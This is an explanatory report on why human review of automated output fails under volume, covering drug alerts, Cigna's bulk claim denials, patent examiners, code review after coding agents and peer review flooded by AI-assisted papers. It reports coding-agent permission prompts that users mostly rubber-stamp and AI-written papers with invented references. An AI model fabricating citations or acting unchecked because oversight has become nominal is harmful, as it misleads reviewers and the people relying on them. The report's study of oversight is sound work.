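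Explanations can make review worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in written cases. They chose less accurately when they got a wrong machine recommendation with an easily understood explanation. An explanation gives clinicians reasons to agree, which they may find persuasive if they can't check them against anything else. A link to the evidence is more useful because reviewers can use it to find reasons to disagree.

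Naito cites experiments in which labelling a text as AI-generated made readers rate it as less accurate, whether or not it was true. This general suspicion doesn't help a reviewer find specific errors, so someone who distrusts a whole report can still approve a false sales figure in it.

Reviewers who have the authority to override a system may not use it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. In Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019, advisers had the formal power to change the result,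 but they had heavy workloads and little training, and in some offices managers discouraged or forbade changes.

Some researchers therefore add that reviewers must want to catch errors, as well as have the time, information, competence and authority to do so. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, did not meet this condition. It compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent them debt notices. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they processed, and many passed notices on without proper review.

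### Alerts and permission requests

To catch errors, hospital software may warn a doctor who prescribes a drug about an allergy, an interaction or an unusual dose, and the doctor has to respond. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. People who see many warnings of little value stop reading them, which is usually called alert fatigue.

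But a high override rate doesn't prove that review is careless, because many alerts should be overridden. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined a sample of overrides in outpatient care and judged about half of them appropriate. That still leaves many warnings that doctors should have heeded.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined why clinicians stop responding to alerts, using records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder in the same patient visit, and acceptance fell further when the same reminder was repeated. Visits with many reminders probably involve sicker patients and more competing tasks, so the reminders may not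 cause the whole drop. Either way, the practical advice for hospitals is to remove the alerts that clinicians rightly ignore.

Programmers who use coding agents face the same problem. An agent may have to ask before it runs a command, edits a file or connects to the internet, and a long task can produce dozens of requests. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of them. Anthropic sells the product and cited this figure as a reason to let software make some of the decisions, but the figure also reflects poorly on the product's original design.

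We can't tell from the 93% approval rate alone whether users were paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them dangerous. One user refuses those five and two harmless ones. Another refuses seven harmless ones and allows all five dangerous ones. Both approve 93%, but only the first user's review is meaningful. To distinguish them, the developer would need to measure how many dangerous requests each user refuses, either by planting some or by examining the requests afterwards.

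Many users stop approving requests one by one. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for beginners. They may have replaced individual approvals with watching the work and stepping in, which can be the better form of review if the agent can't do anything irreversible before they notice. If it can, approval prompts that nobody reads give about the same protection as no prompts.

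### Patent examiners with less time

The effect of time pressure on real reviewers is hard to measure because busy offices differ from quiet ones in other ways. Promotions at the US patent office provide a good test because they cut an examiner's hours per application, on the assumption that experienced people work faster, but leave the job much the same. The examiner still searches earlier patents and publications, then decides whether the invention is new and not obvious.

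Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through a series of these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* Promoted examiners searched less, made fewer of the rejections that take effort to prepare, and granted more patents of lower validity. Frakes and Wasserman assessed validity partly by looking at how the European and Japanese patent offices had treated the same inventions.

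The study compares the same examiners before and after promotion, so the office promoting lenient people can't explain the result. Promotion also brings other changes, such as more experience and independence, that might make an examiner more generous. But experience should improve the search for earlier inventions, not shorten it, and it wouldn't obviously make the extra patents worse.

This is probably the best evidence that qualified, authorised reviewers let more errors through when they have less time. It also shows which way they err. A patent examiner has to justify a rejection in writing, while a grant ends the matter, so the hurried examiner grants. In an organisation where saying no is the easier answer, haste should produce more rejections. (Reviewers can also respond by falling behind, and many software teams took longer over reviews instead of waving code through.)

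### 1.2 seconds per claim

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the investigative newsroom ProPublica in March 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. In two months of 2022, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Becker's, in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, relays a former Cigna doctor's account that "We literally click and submit" and that 50 denials took 10 seconds.

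At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time, or two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. An adult reading at average speed gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds. Spending four minutes on each denial would have taken 20,000 hours, or roughly a year of work for ten doctors.

A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes internal Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before an expensive treatment. A former medical director named Day recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job in that time. The bulk denials were a different task, because they concerned bills for care that patients had already received, but Cigna's target for a doctor's decision on a prior authorisation was still 200 times the average time spent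 on a bulk denial.

Cigna's reviewers met two of the four conditions for meaningful review, since they were qualified doctors and had the authority to pay a claim. They lacked time and the information in the patient's file. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. This defense has some merit, because a doctor may have nothing to add when a decision depends only on whether a billing code matches a list. But such a decision is automatic, and putting a doctor's name on it falsely suggests that the doctor examined the claim.

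By May 2023, a congressional committee and regulators were questioning Cigna about the system its doctors used to deny claims (*Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System That Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims*, 2023). The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna health plans then brought a class action in California, alleging that the company had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna replied that it used the technology to verify coding. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue.

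### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, suggests why organisations might keep human reviewers even if they often can't catch errors. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that operator had little real control. Her cases include the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had only a few minutes to understand a confusing situation.

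In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that she was too distracted to react in time and that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers were watching. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The case is a hard one for Elish's argument because the driver was plainly at fault, but Uber had also given her the kind of watching job that Mackworth's volunteers did badly after half an hour.

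Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Because the policies assume that they can, governments feel justified in adopting flawed algorithms, and responsibility shifts from the agency that bought the system to the employee who reviews its output. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it.

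The reply to Elish and Green is that imperfect review still does some good. The volunteers searching for rare tools still found 70% of them. People also have a reason to take more care with a submission if they know someone may review it. Review leaves records too. Nobody could have calculated the 1.2 seconds per claim in the Cigna story if the company hadn't required a doctor to sign each denial and logged the time. And when a reviewer is named, the person affected has somebody to appeal to.

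Whether imperfect review is worth having depends on what the organisation would do without it. Suppose a system makes 100 harmful errors a month and hurried reviewers catch 40 of them. If nothing else changes, review prevents 40 harms. But suppose managers test the system less thoroughly because they expect reviewers to catch its mistakes, and it makes 200 errors instead. If reviewers still catch 40%, 120 errors get through, 20 more than with the original testing and no review. The EDPS warns of this temptation and describes hospitals using IBM's Watson for Oncology, where the provider relied on doctors to catch unsafe treatment recommendations that many had neither the time nor the understanding to challenge.

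So Green's demand for evidence is stronger than the reply allows, but it doesn't require getting rid of reviewers. An organisation that knows its reviewers catch 40% of errors can decide how much more testing it needs, and it can tell a court or a customer what a reviewer's signature means. Most organisations can count approvals, and some can measure how long reviews take, but few know their detection rate, because measuring it requires checking reviewers' work against errors whose locations are already known.

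## What has happened to code review as AI writes more of the code?

Software is the best-measured case of output growing faster than people can review it, because programmers' tools record the time of every change, comment and approval. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, up from 538 million the year before, according to Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*. Agents now open more than 40% of the site's pull requests, up from 17% in March.

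### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out how much of the extra code becomes software that people can use. They used internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help identify when each developer first used an AI tool. They distinguished autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, from agents that work alongside the programmer and from autonomous agents that work on a task alone and return a result.

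Developers who adopt a new tool may already be unusually active. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and over the 12 weeks before it, and compared how the output of the two changed. Taking the comparison from a year earlier matters because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately. As a check, they ran the same test on coding tools without AI. The method can't fully rule out that people adopt agents just as they start a big project, which would make the agents look more productive than they are.

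For developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, the estimates were:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits (saved sets of changes, each with a short description) rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases (numbered versions packaged for users) by only 30%. Autocomplete accounts for 10 percentage points of the rise in releases and agents working alongside the programmer for 20, so the total seems to include nothing for autonomous agents.

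To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number describes how easily one input can replace the other. If it were infinite, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of human work. If it were zero, the two would only be useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A value of 0.25 is close to the shoes. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, a stage produces

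Y = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³)/2]^(−1/3)

where A is the material that AI supplies and H is human effort, both equal to 1 before adoption. (The −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25.) Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, and no amount of extra code gets past that.

Review is only one of the human stages in this model and can't explain the whole loss. The biggest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 2.8, comes before any colleague has seen the code and means that each commit contains about six times as many lines. Review happens between pull requests and releases, where the multiple falls from 2.5 to 1.3. Some of that fall may come from testing or from teams putting more changes into each release.

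Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. Either many of the new apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that AI slows programmers down, but METR (2026) thinks developers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026. It couldn't measure the gain reliably in a new experiment, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

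### Slower reviews at 655 companies

GitHub's public projects and the app stores leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied that kind of work using data from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work. Jellyfish's records link code to Jira, where teams list their tasks as "issues". A team resolves an issue when the code for it goes into use, so resolved issues are a rough measure of finished work.

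Companies adopted AI agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at companies that had just adopted them with changes over the same months at companies that had not. This comparison works if the timing of adoption has little to do with how fast a company was growing. They argue that the timing mostly depends on how long legal approval, security checks and small trials take.

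Their paper has changed as the data have grown. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the results from the 14 November version, and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports some earlier results.

| Effect of adopting agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
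| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time in review | +49% (to merge) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The result for finished work has changed the most. With the data to March, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Their best estimate is now a rise of 13.7%, though the evidence that it differs from zero is statistically borderline. Companies may be getting better at using agents, or the agents may have improved. The set of companies also changed between the versions, so the passage of time doesn't fully explain the difference. Finished work is still growing much more slowly than code. Bigger tasks are probably not the reason, since Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue should take and found no change in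 the average.

In the newer data, changes wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself takes 58.5% longer.

Companies have responded by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%. TechRadar's *AI made coding faster. It didn’t make software simpler* describes a similar shift in open-source projects, where researchers at Tilburg University found in 2025 that experienced developers reviewed more and their own coding output fell by nearly 20%.

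Review labour rose by 43.4%, almost the same as the 44% rise in lines of code. If the two estimates are comparable, reviewers spend about as much effort per line as before, and only about 6% more per pull request. So the 58.5% is probably mostly waiting, for example while an author makes corrections, rather than longer reading by reviewers.

Hiring more engineers wouldn't quickly remove the bottleneck, because review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A company can hire an engineer in a few weeks, but the new engineer then has to learn how the system works before they can review it with the same familiarity.

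In the newer version, people still did most of the reviewing, even though 79.1% of companies had adopted AI review tools. AI tools left 23.3% of review comments in the data to March.

### What reviewers find hard

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers why reviews take longer, which pull request records can't show. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code at the same large software company. They don't name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. The survey drew 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, about 9% of those invited, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

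Among respondents who could compare, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% said it had become easier. Oversized changes were the most common complaint, and 47% met one in at least half of the cases. While 60% said this happened more often than before AI, 13% said it happened less often. Authors were also more often unable to explain their own changes. One interviewee complained that people who asked for reviews were in a rush and "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

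Reviewers used to save time by lightly checking code from colleagues whose code usually worked. One interviewee said this no longer helps because nobody knows how closely the colleague looked at what the agent wrote, so every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. Review time per change can therefore rise even when the code is no worse, because the reviewer knows less about how the author produced it.

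Some things have improved or stayed the same. 47% of respondents said descriptions of changes lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said more often. Responses showed no clear change in how often pull requests lacked evidence of testing. And 71% said they now concentrate more on design and purpose than on small mistakes, partly because AI tools deal with the small mistakes first.

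In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review, and one interviewee had written a review agent for that reason. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI review is useless, but it does show that a company can give nearly everyone these tools and still have overloaded reviewers. In addition, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

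Newman and colleagues also asked which measures helped, apart from AI review. People could choose up to two from those they had used or seen:

| Measure | Used or seen | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
| Somebody writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
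| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks oversized changes | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Training and sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The most popular measures give work back to the author, who can most easily find out the reasons for a change. The ranking is biased toward common measures, though, because people could choose only those they had come across. Training scores low in the last column, but most of the people who had seen it tried chose it, compared with only about a third for adding reviewers or hours. These are opinions about what helped, and nobody has yet tested whether the measures catch more errors.

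### Brake or safeguard

The delays suggest that human review holds back productivity. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, if review stays at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, which would leave companies with 2.8 times as much software as in the slow case. These are model results, not forecasts, but they give managers a strong reason to ask why review takes so long.

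Woodruff reads the same data differently and concludes that reviewers are catching the lower-quality changes and sending them back. Two days before his article on the paper, he had published an essay arguing that most teams approve the growing volume of code without much thought, and that what they release breaks more often. The paper persuaded him that he was wrong about the typical company. More changes come in, and they are of lower quality by Chen and Stratton's model, yet customers get slightly more software and teams record no more bugs than before.

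The best evidence for this is that the share of pull requests human reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled in the earlier data, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). Slower reviewing alone would not explain that increase.

The increase in comments is weaker evidence. Suppose a typical pull request used to get 100 comments, all from people, and now gets 135. If AI tools leave 23.3% of them, people leave about 104, hardly more than before. This calculation is rough because it combines an average across the sample with an estimated effect of adoption, but it suggests that AI tools could account for most of the extra comments.

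Both readings can be true of the same review. A reviewer who takes three days to get to a change and then finds a serious fault has delayed the software and protected its users. To judge whether the delay was worth it, a company would need to know how many faults a faster review would have missed. No company in the data provides that comparison.

Woodruff warns that a company can reduce its review times in two ways that look the same on a dashboard. It can make changes smaller and easier to understand, or it can raise the threshold below which changes pass automatically and reward teams for merging quickly. The 341.4% gain in the simulation is useful only if the faster reviews still catch errors.

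### Signs of skimming

Not every team reviews code more closely as AI writes more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. According to Newman and colleagues' summary of the case, the review load rose in step, and AI review largely replaced human review. In Newman and colleagues' own survey, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they did a less thorough review than they wanted. Respondents who said this had become more common far outnumbered those who said it had become rarer.

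*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers across 103 GitHub projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers on projects with no agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. Developers who worked with agents wrote descriptions that were 76.8% longer and tested somewhat more.

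That comparison may understate AI's effect, because the 228 developers worked during the same period and some of them could have used AI tools that left no trace in the project. If they did, the comparison would hide any effect that AI had on both groups. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their comparison group from a year earlier. Awan's results are good evidence that visible agents didn't make reviewers on those projects more careless than others, but weaker evidence that AI had nothing to do with the trend.

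The disagreement with Chen and Stratton about speed may be due to who does the reviewing. Companies can order employees to spend more time on reviews, and those in the Jellyfish data did shift employees toward reviewing. Many open-source reviewers are volunteers, so nobody can reassign them.

### Bugs, failed builds and reverted changes

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer after companies adopted agents, and the estimated change was slightly negative. Since pull requests rose by 35.7%, that would mean about a quarter fewer bug reports per pull request. This is the most reassuring figure in this literature, but it counts only the faults that somebody notices and reports, and a programmer may not bother to report a fault that an agent can fix in a few minutes.

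*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing programs for statistical analysis in economics. Using agents eliminated almost all the loud failures, in which the program doesn't run or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the program runs and gives a wrong number. Most of the remaining failures were therefore silent, and a reviewer wouldn't find them just by checking that the program runs and reports every result.

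In Newman and colleagues' survey, too, respondents were more likely to say that subtly incorrect code had become more common (40%) than rarer (26%). One interviewee described an AI fix that solved the original problem but would have damaged the way almost everyone views their mail. The team discovered this only after merging the fix.

Automated checks stop many faults before they reach users. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically, analysed 28 million runs. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that activity rose by 59%, but the median team's throughput fell by 7% on its main branch, the version of the code that teams usually release from. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A failed build means an automated check caught a fault, so the low rate suggests that more faulty code is arriving, but it is little evidence of how much gets past all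 the checks.

Anthropic's figures for its Claude Code team are more encouraging. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share later reverted, or undone, fell by over 40%, according to @IT, a Japanese technology site. An exact doubling and an exact 40% fall would still mean 20% more reverts in total. Anthropic sells the agent that writes and reviews this code, and its engineers probably know better than most how to use it.

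### Data from companies that sell the tools

The most alarming figures tend to come from companies with something to sell. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address* (2026), a marketing page, cites a finding by the analytics company Faros that median review time rose 441% under heavy AI use. That is nearly eight times the increase in Chen and Stratton's data.

LinearB, another analytics company, examined 2.7 million pull requests and found that those from agents waited more than five times as long for review as others, according to Business News This Week's *LinearB launches Agentic Studio*. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that teams in the best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's, while teams in weaker organisations merged only 37% of agents'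 requests. One plausible reason, according to ETN, is that a change written by an agent may have no clear owner to press for a review.

But LinearB compares different pull requests. If teams give agents the jobs that nobody urgently needs, those changes will wait longer whoever writes them. So the fivefold gap doesn't mean that giving a task to an agent makes its review take five times as long.

Chen and Stratton's data come from a vendor's customers too. Companies that pay to measure their engineers are probably more disciplined than average, as Woodruff notes, and they may be better at protecting review. But Chen and Stratton use a different method, comparing each company with its own past and with other Jellyfish customers over the same months, so a sample of unusually careful companies shouldn't distort the estimate for those companies. Such a sample does make the estimate a poor guide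 to a start-up with six programmers and no formal review. Jellyfish checked the paper for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

Long waits for review can also have causes other than too much code. Kraken, a LinearB customer, found that its reviews were slow because reviewers were in different time zones or unavailable, not because changes were large. In four months, the company cut its 90th-percentile review time by more than half.

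### Outages, security flaws and lost understanding

None of the large studies measures outages. Chen and Stratton have no data on incidents, although one of the 21 engineers they interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits. That engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve any AI-written code. One serious outage can do more harm than hundreds of small bugs, so a system could become safer or more dangerous even if the number of bug reports stays flat.

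Security flaws are even less likely to appear in these figures. A flaw that lets a stranger read private data doesn't stop the program from working, so users have no reason to report it until someone exploits it. Demirer and colleagues can infer quality only from consumer data such as ratings and downloads, and an app with a hidden flaw can do well on both.

The loss of understanding is slower and harder to measure. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that reviews had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like a relay between the author and the author's language model. Respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the code, with 43% saying it had and 38% saying it had not. Another interviewee had built a review agent but hesitated to let it run on its own, because reviewing was their main way of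 learning what was happening in the product.

Companies now rely on reviewers who already know the code, and many of those people learned it by writing and reviewing it themselves. If agents write and review the code instead, fewer people will gain that knowledge, and companies could eventually lose some of their capacity to review. The shortage may not show until the experienced reviewers leave. Only 8% of the survey's respondents had started reviewing after AI tools arrived, too few to show whether newcomers are learning the code as well as their more experienced colleagues did.

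## How have journals, conferences and other open channels coped with AI-assisted submissions?

A company can slow its own agents down, but journals, conferences and open-source projects get most of their work from outsiders. Anyone may submit, submitting takes little effort, and the few people qualified to judge a submission are often unpaid. Ronacher mentions OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 2,500 pull requests open at once. Many requests in such a backlog eventually can no longer be merged because the surrounding code has changed, and by then the contributors may have lost interest.

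Poor review of scientific papers can also do harm outside science. Naito recalls a 2020 paper on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against Covid-19. Nobody could verify the paper's data, and it was retracted, but the World Health Organization had already paused part of a major trial because of it.

### How much more is arriving

arXiv is a free server where researchers post preprints, papers that have usually not been through peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each one is a piece of scholarship and in the right category, but they do not referee it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's own counts: 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na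 rzecz AI?* adds a figure of 26,646 for September 2025, so growth was 30% in the first of those two years and 51% in the second. The papers from September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

Other channels have grown too. In the table below, the publishers' figures come from Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). The figures for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, come from *Explaining the New Policies* by the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's own latest number is from its public list in November 2026. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) gives the figure for CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and Naito reports the one for Japanese patents.

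| Channel | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals | 3.5 million (2024) | 4.2 million (2025) | +20% |
| Springer Nature journals | about 2.4 million (2024) | 3.1 million (2025) | more than +30% |
| ICLR | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) | +200% |
| CVPR | about 13,000 (2025) | 16,092 (2026) | +24% |
| STOC | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | +108% |
| Japanese patent applications | about 30,000 (November 2025) | 82,188 (December 2025) | +170% |

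AI does not explain all of this growth. ICLR's organisers point out that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the work. The trade press linked the Japanese surge to AI-assisted drafting, but a one-month surge could also reflect a few applicants filing in bulk. Preprint authors' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3% after they adopted language models, which is better evidence that AI caused part of the growth.

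Editors find it harder to recruit reviewers. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If the two figures cover roughly the same years, editors had to send about twice as many invitations to get about the same number of acceptances (2 × 22/43 is about 1.02).

Some people who agree to review a paper then have AI write the review. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. He also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer-science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up, so the reviewers of those papers seem not to have checked the references. A study described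 by The Next Web found a much lower but fast-rising rate, from one paper in 2,828 with a fake reference in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Checking AI output seems to take up authors' time as well as referees'. Achim cites a survey by Codreanu and colleagues (2026) in which 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI estimated that they spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output.

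### Cheap writing removes a signal

Writing an ambitious paper used to be hard, so editors could learn something about authors from whether they had managed it. Suppose a careful review by a good journal is worth 10 units of effort to any author, and an ambitious paper takes a strong researcher 6 units to write and a weak one 14. If the editor reserves careful review for ambitious papers, only strong researchers will write them. Once AI halves the effort, to 3 and 7 units, weak researchers gain by writing them too. The editor could demand papers twice as ambitious, which would bring the effort back to 6 and 14, but reviewers would then have twice as much to check, and four times as much after another halving.

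Achim builds a general model of this problem. Each researcher knows the quality of their project and chooses its scope. The editor sees the scope but not the quality, and decides how deeply reviewers should examine each paper. The aim is to maximize "verified value", the scientific contribution that review can be expected to establish. Reviewers volunteer more time when an hour of their work establishes more.

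An editor who could see quality would move review hours to wherever they were worth more, until an extra hour was worth the same on every paper. When quality is hidden, the best available policy gives strong papers too little scrutiny and weak papers too much. Reviewing strong papers more deeply would make it more tempting to imitate them, so the editor limits how much review they get. As writing gets easier, keeping the two groups separate eventually requires more than any finite amount of reviewer time, and the editor has to treat them more alike.

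Beyond some level of technology, verified knowledge therefore stops growing and may fall, even though the editor is doing everything right. Reviewers see that their time achieves less, so they offer less of it, which makes the loss worse. Achim also shows that the same technology would not cause this loss if quality were visible. So in this model the harm comes from losing the signal of quality. Extra volume would add to that harm.

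There is some evidence that editors who still treat polished prose as a sign of a good manuscript will be misled. Achim cites research finding that manuscripts with more sophisticated writing were more likely to be published when people wrote without AI, but less likely when they used a language model. Another study he cites found that generative AI made it harder for employers to identify stronger workers from their tailored job applications.

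The model depends on two assumptions that might not hold. Achim assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but not quicker to review, though he accepts that better checking tools would increase verified knowledge. He also assumes that authors benefit from deep review because it establishes the value of their work. But an author who only wants another publication would prefer a hurried referee and be put off by deep review, so an editor might do better to examine doubtful papers more closely. The model also doesn't predict when the threshold will be reached, and society could still be better off overall because research takes less work to produce.

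### When honest work stops paying

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, look at authors' incentives instead. They suppose that reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by appearances, such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose. This share depends on capacity:

q = min(1, B/(R × C))

R is the number of claims arriving in a period, C is the cost of getting decisive evidence on one of them, and B is the amount of such checking the community can do. An author has one unit of effort and puts a part e of it into getting the result right and the rest into making it look good. The score the author expects is

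f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f(e) is the return to honest work, which rises with effort but ever more slowly, and γ is how well polish pays when nobody checks. The author puts no effort at all into getting the result right if

(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0)

where f′(0) is the return to the first bit of honest effort. Take f(e) = 2e − e², so that f′(0) is 2. If reviewers check half of the papers and γ is 2, the author does best by splitting the effort evenly. If a flood of papers reduces the checked share to a fifth and AI tools raise γ to 2.5, then (1 − q)γ is 2 and honest effort drops to zero.

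You and colleagues warn that a conference can look healthy after this has happened. They measure its health by the correlation between the scores it gives and the true quality of the papers:

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

Here r is the variance of the errors reviewers make when judging by appearances, divided by the variance of true quality. With q at a fifth and r at 0.1, the correlation is 0.97, although authors have every reason to stop caring about the truth. The formula squares 1 − q, which looks like a mistake. If reviewers either check a paper or don't, the term should be 1 − q, which gives 0.96. The argument is also not quite consistent, because the formula keeps r fixed. If authors really stopped doing honest work, the variation in quality would change, and so would r.

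The paper calls collapse a mathematical inevitability if checking capacity stays the same while claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially. That follows only if authors care about nothing except their score, and it ignores punishment. If authors in the example above lost up to 5 points when their papers were checked, in proportion to the effort they spent on appearances, they would go back to splitting their effort evenly, even though reviewers would still check only a fifth of the papers.

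arXiv brought in a punishment of this kind in May 2026. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", for example references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year is up, 404 Media reports, they face a further condition: their papers have to pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will take them. A section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

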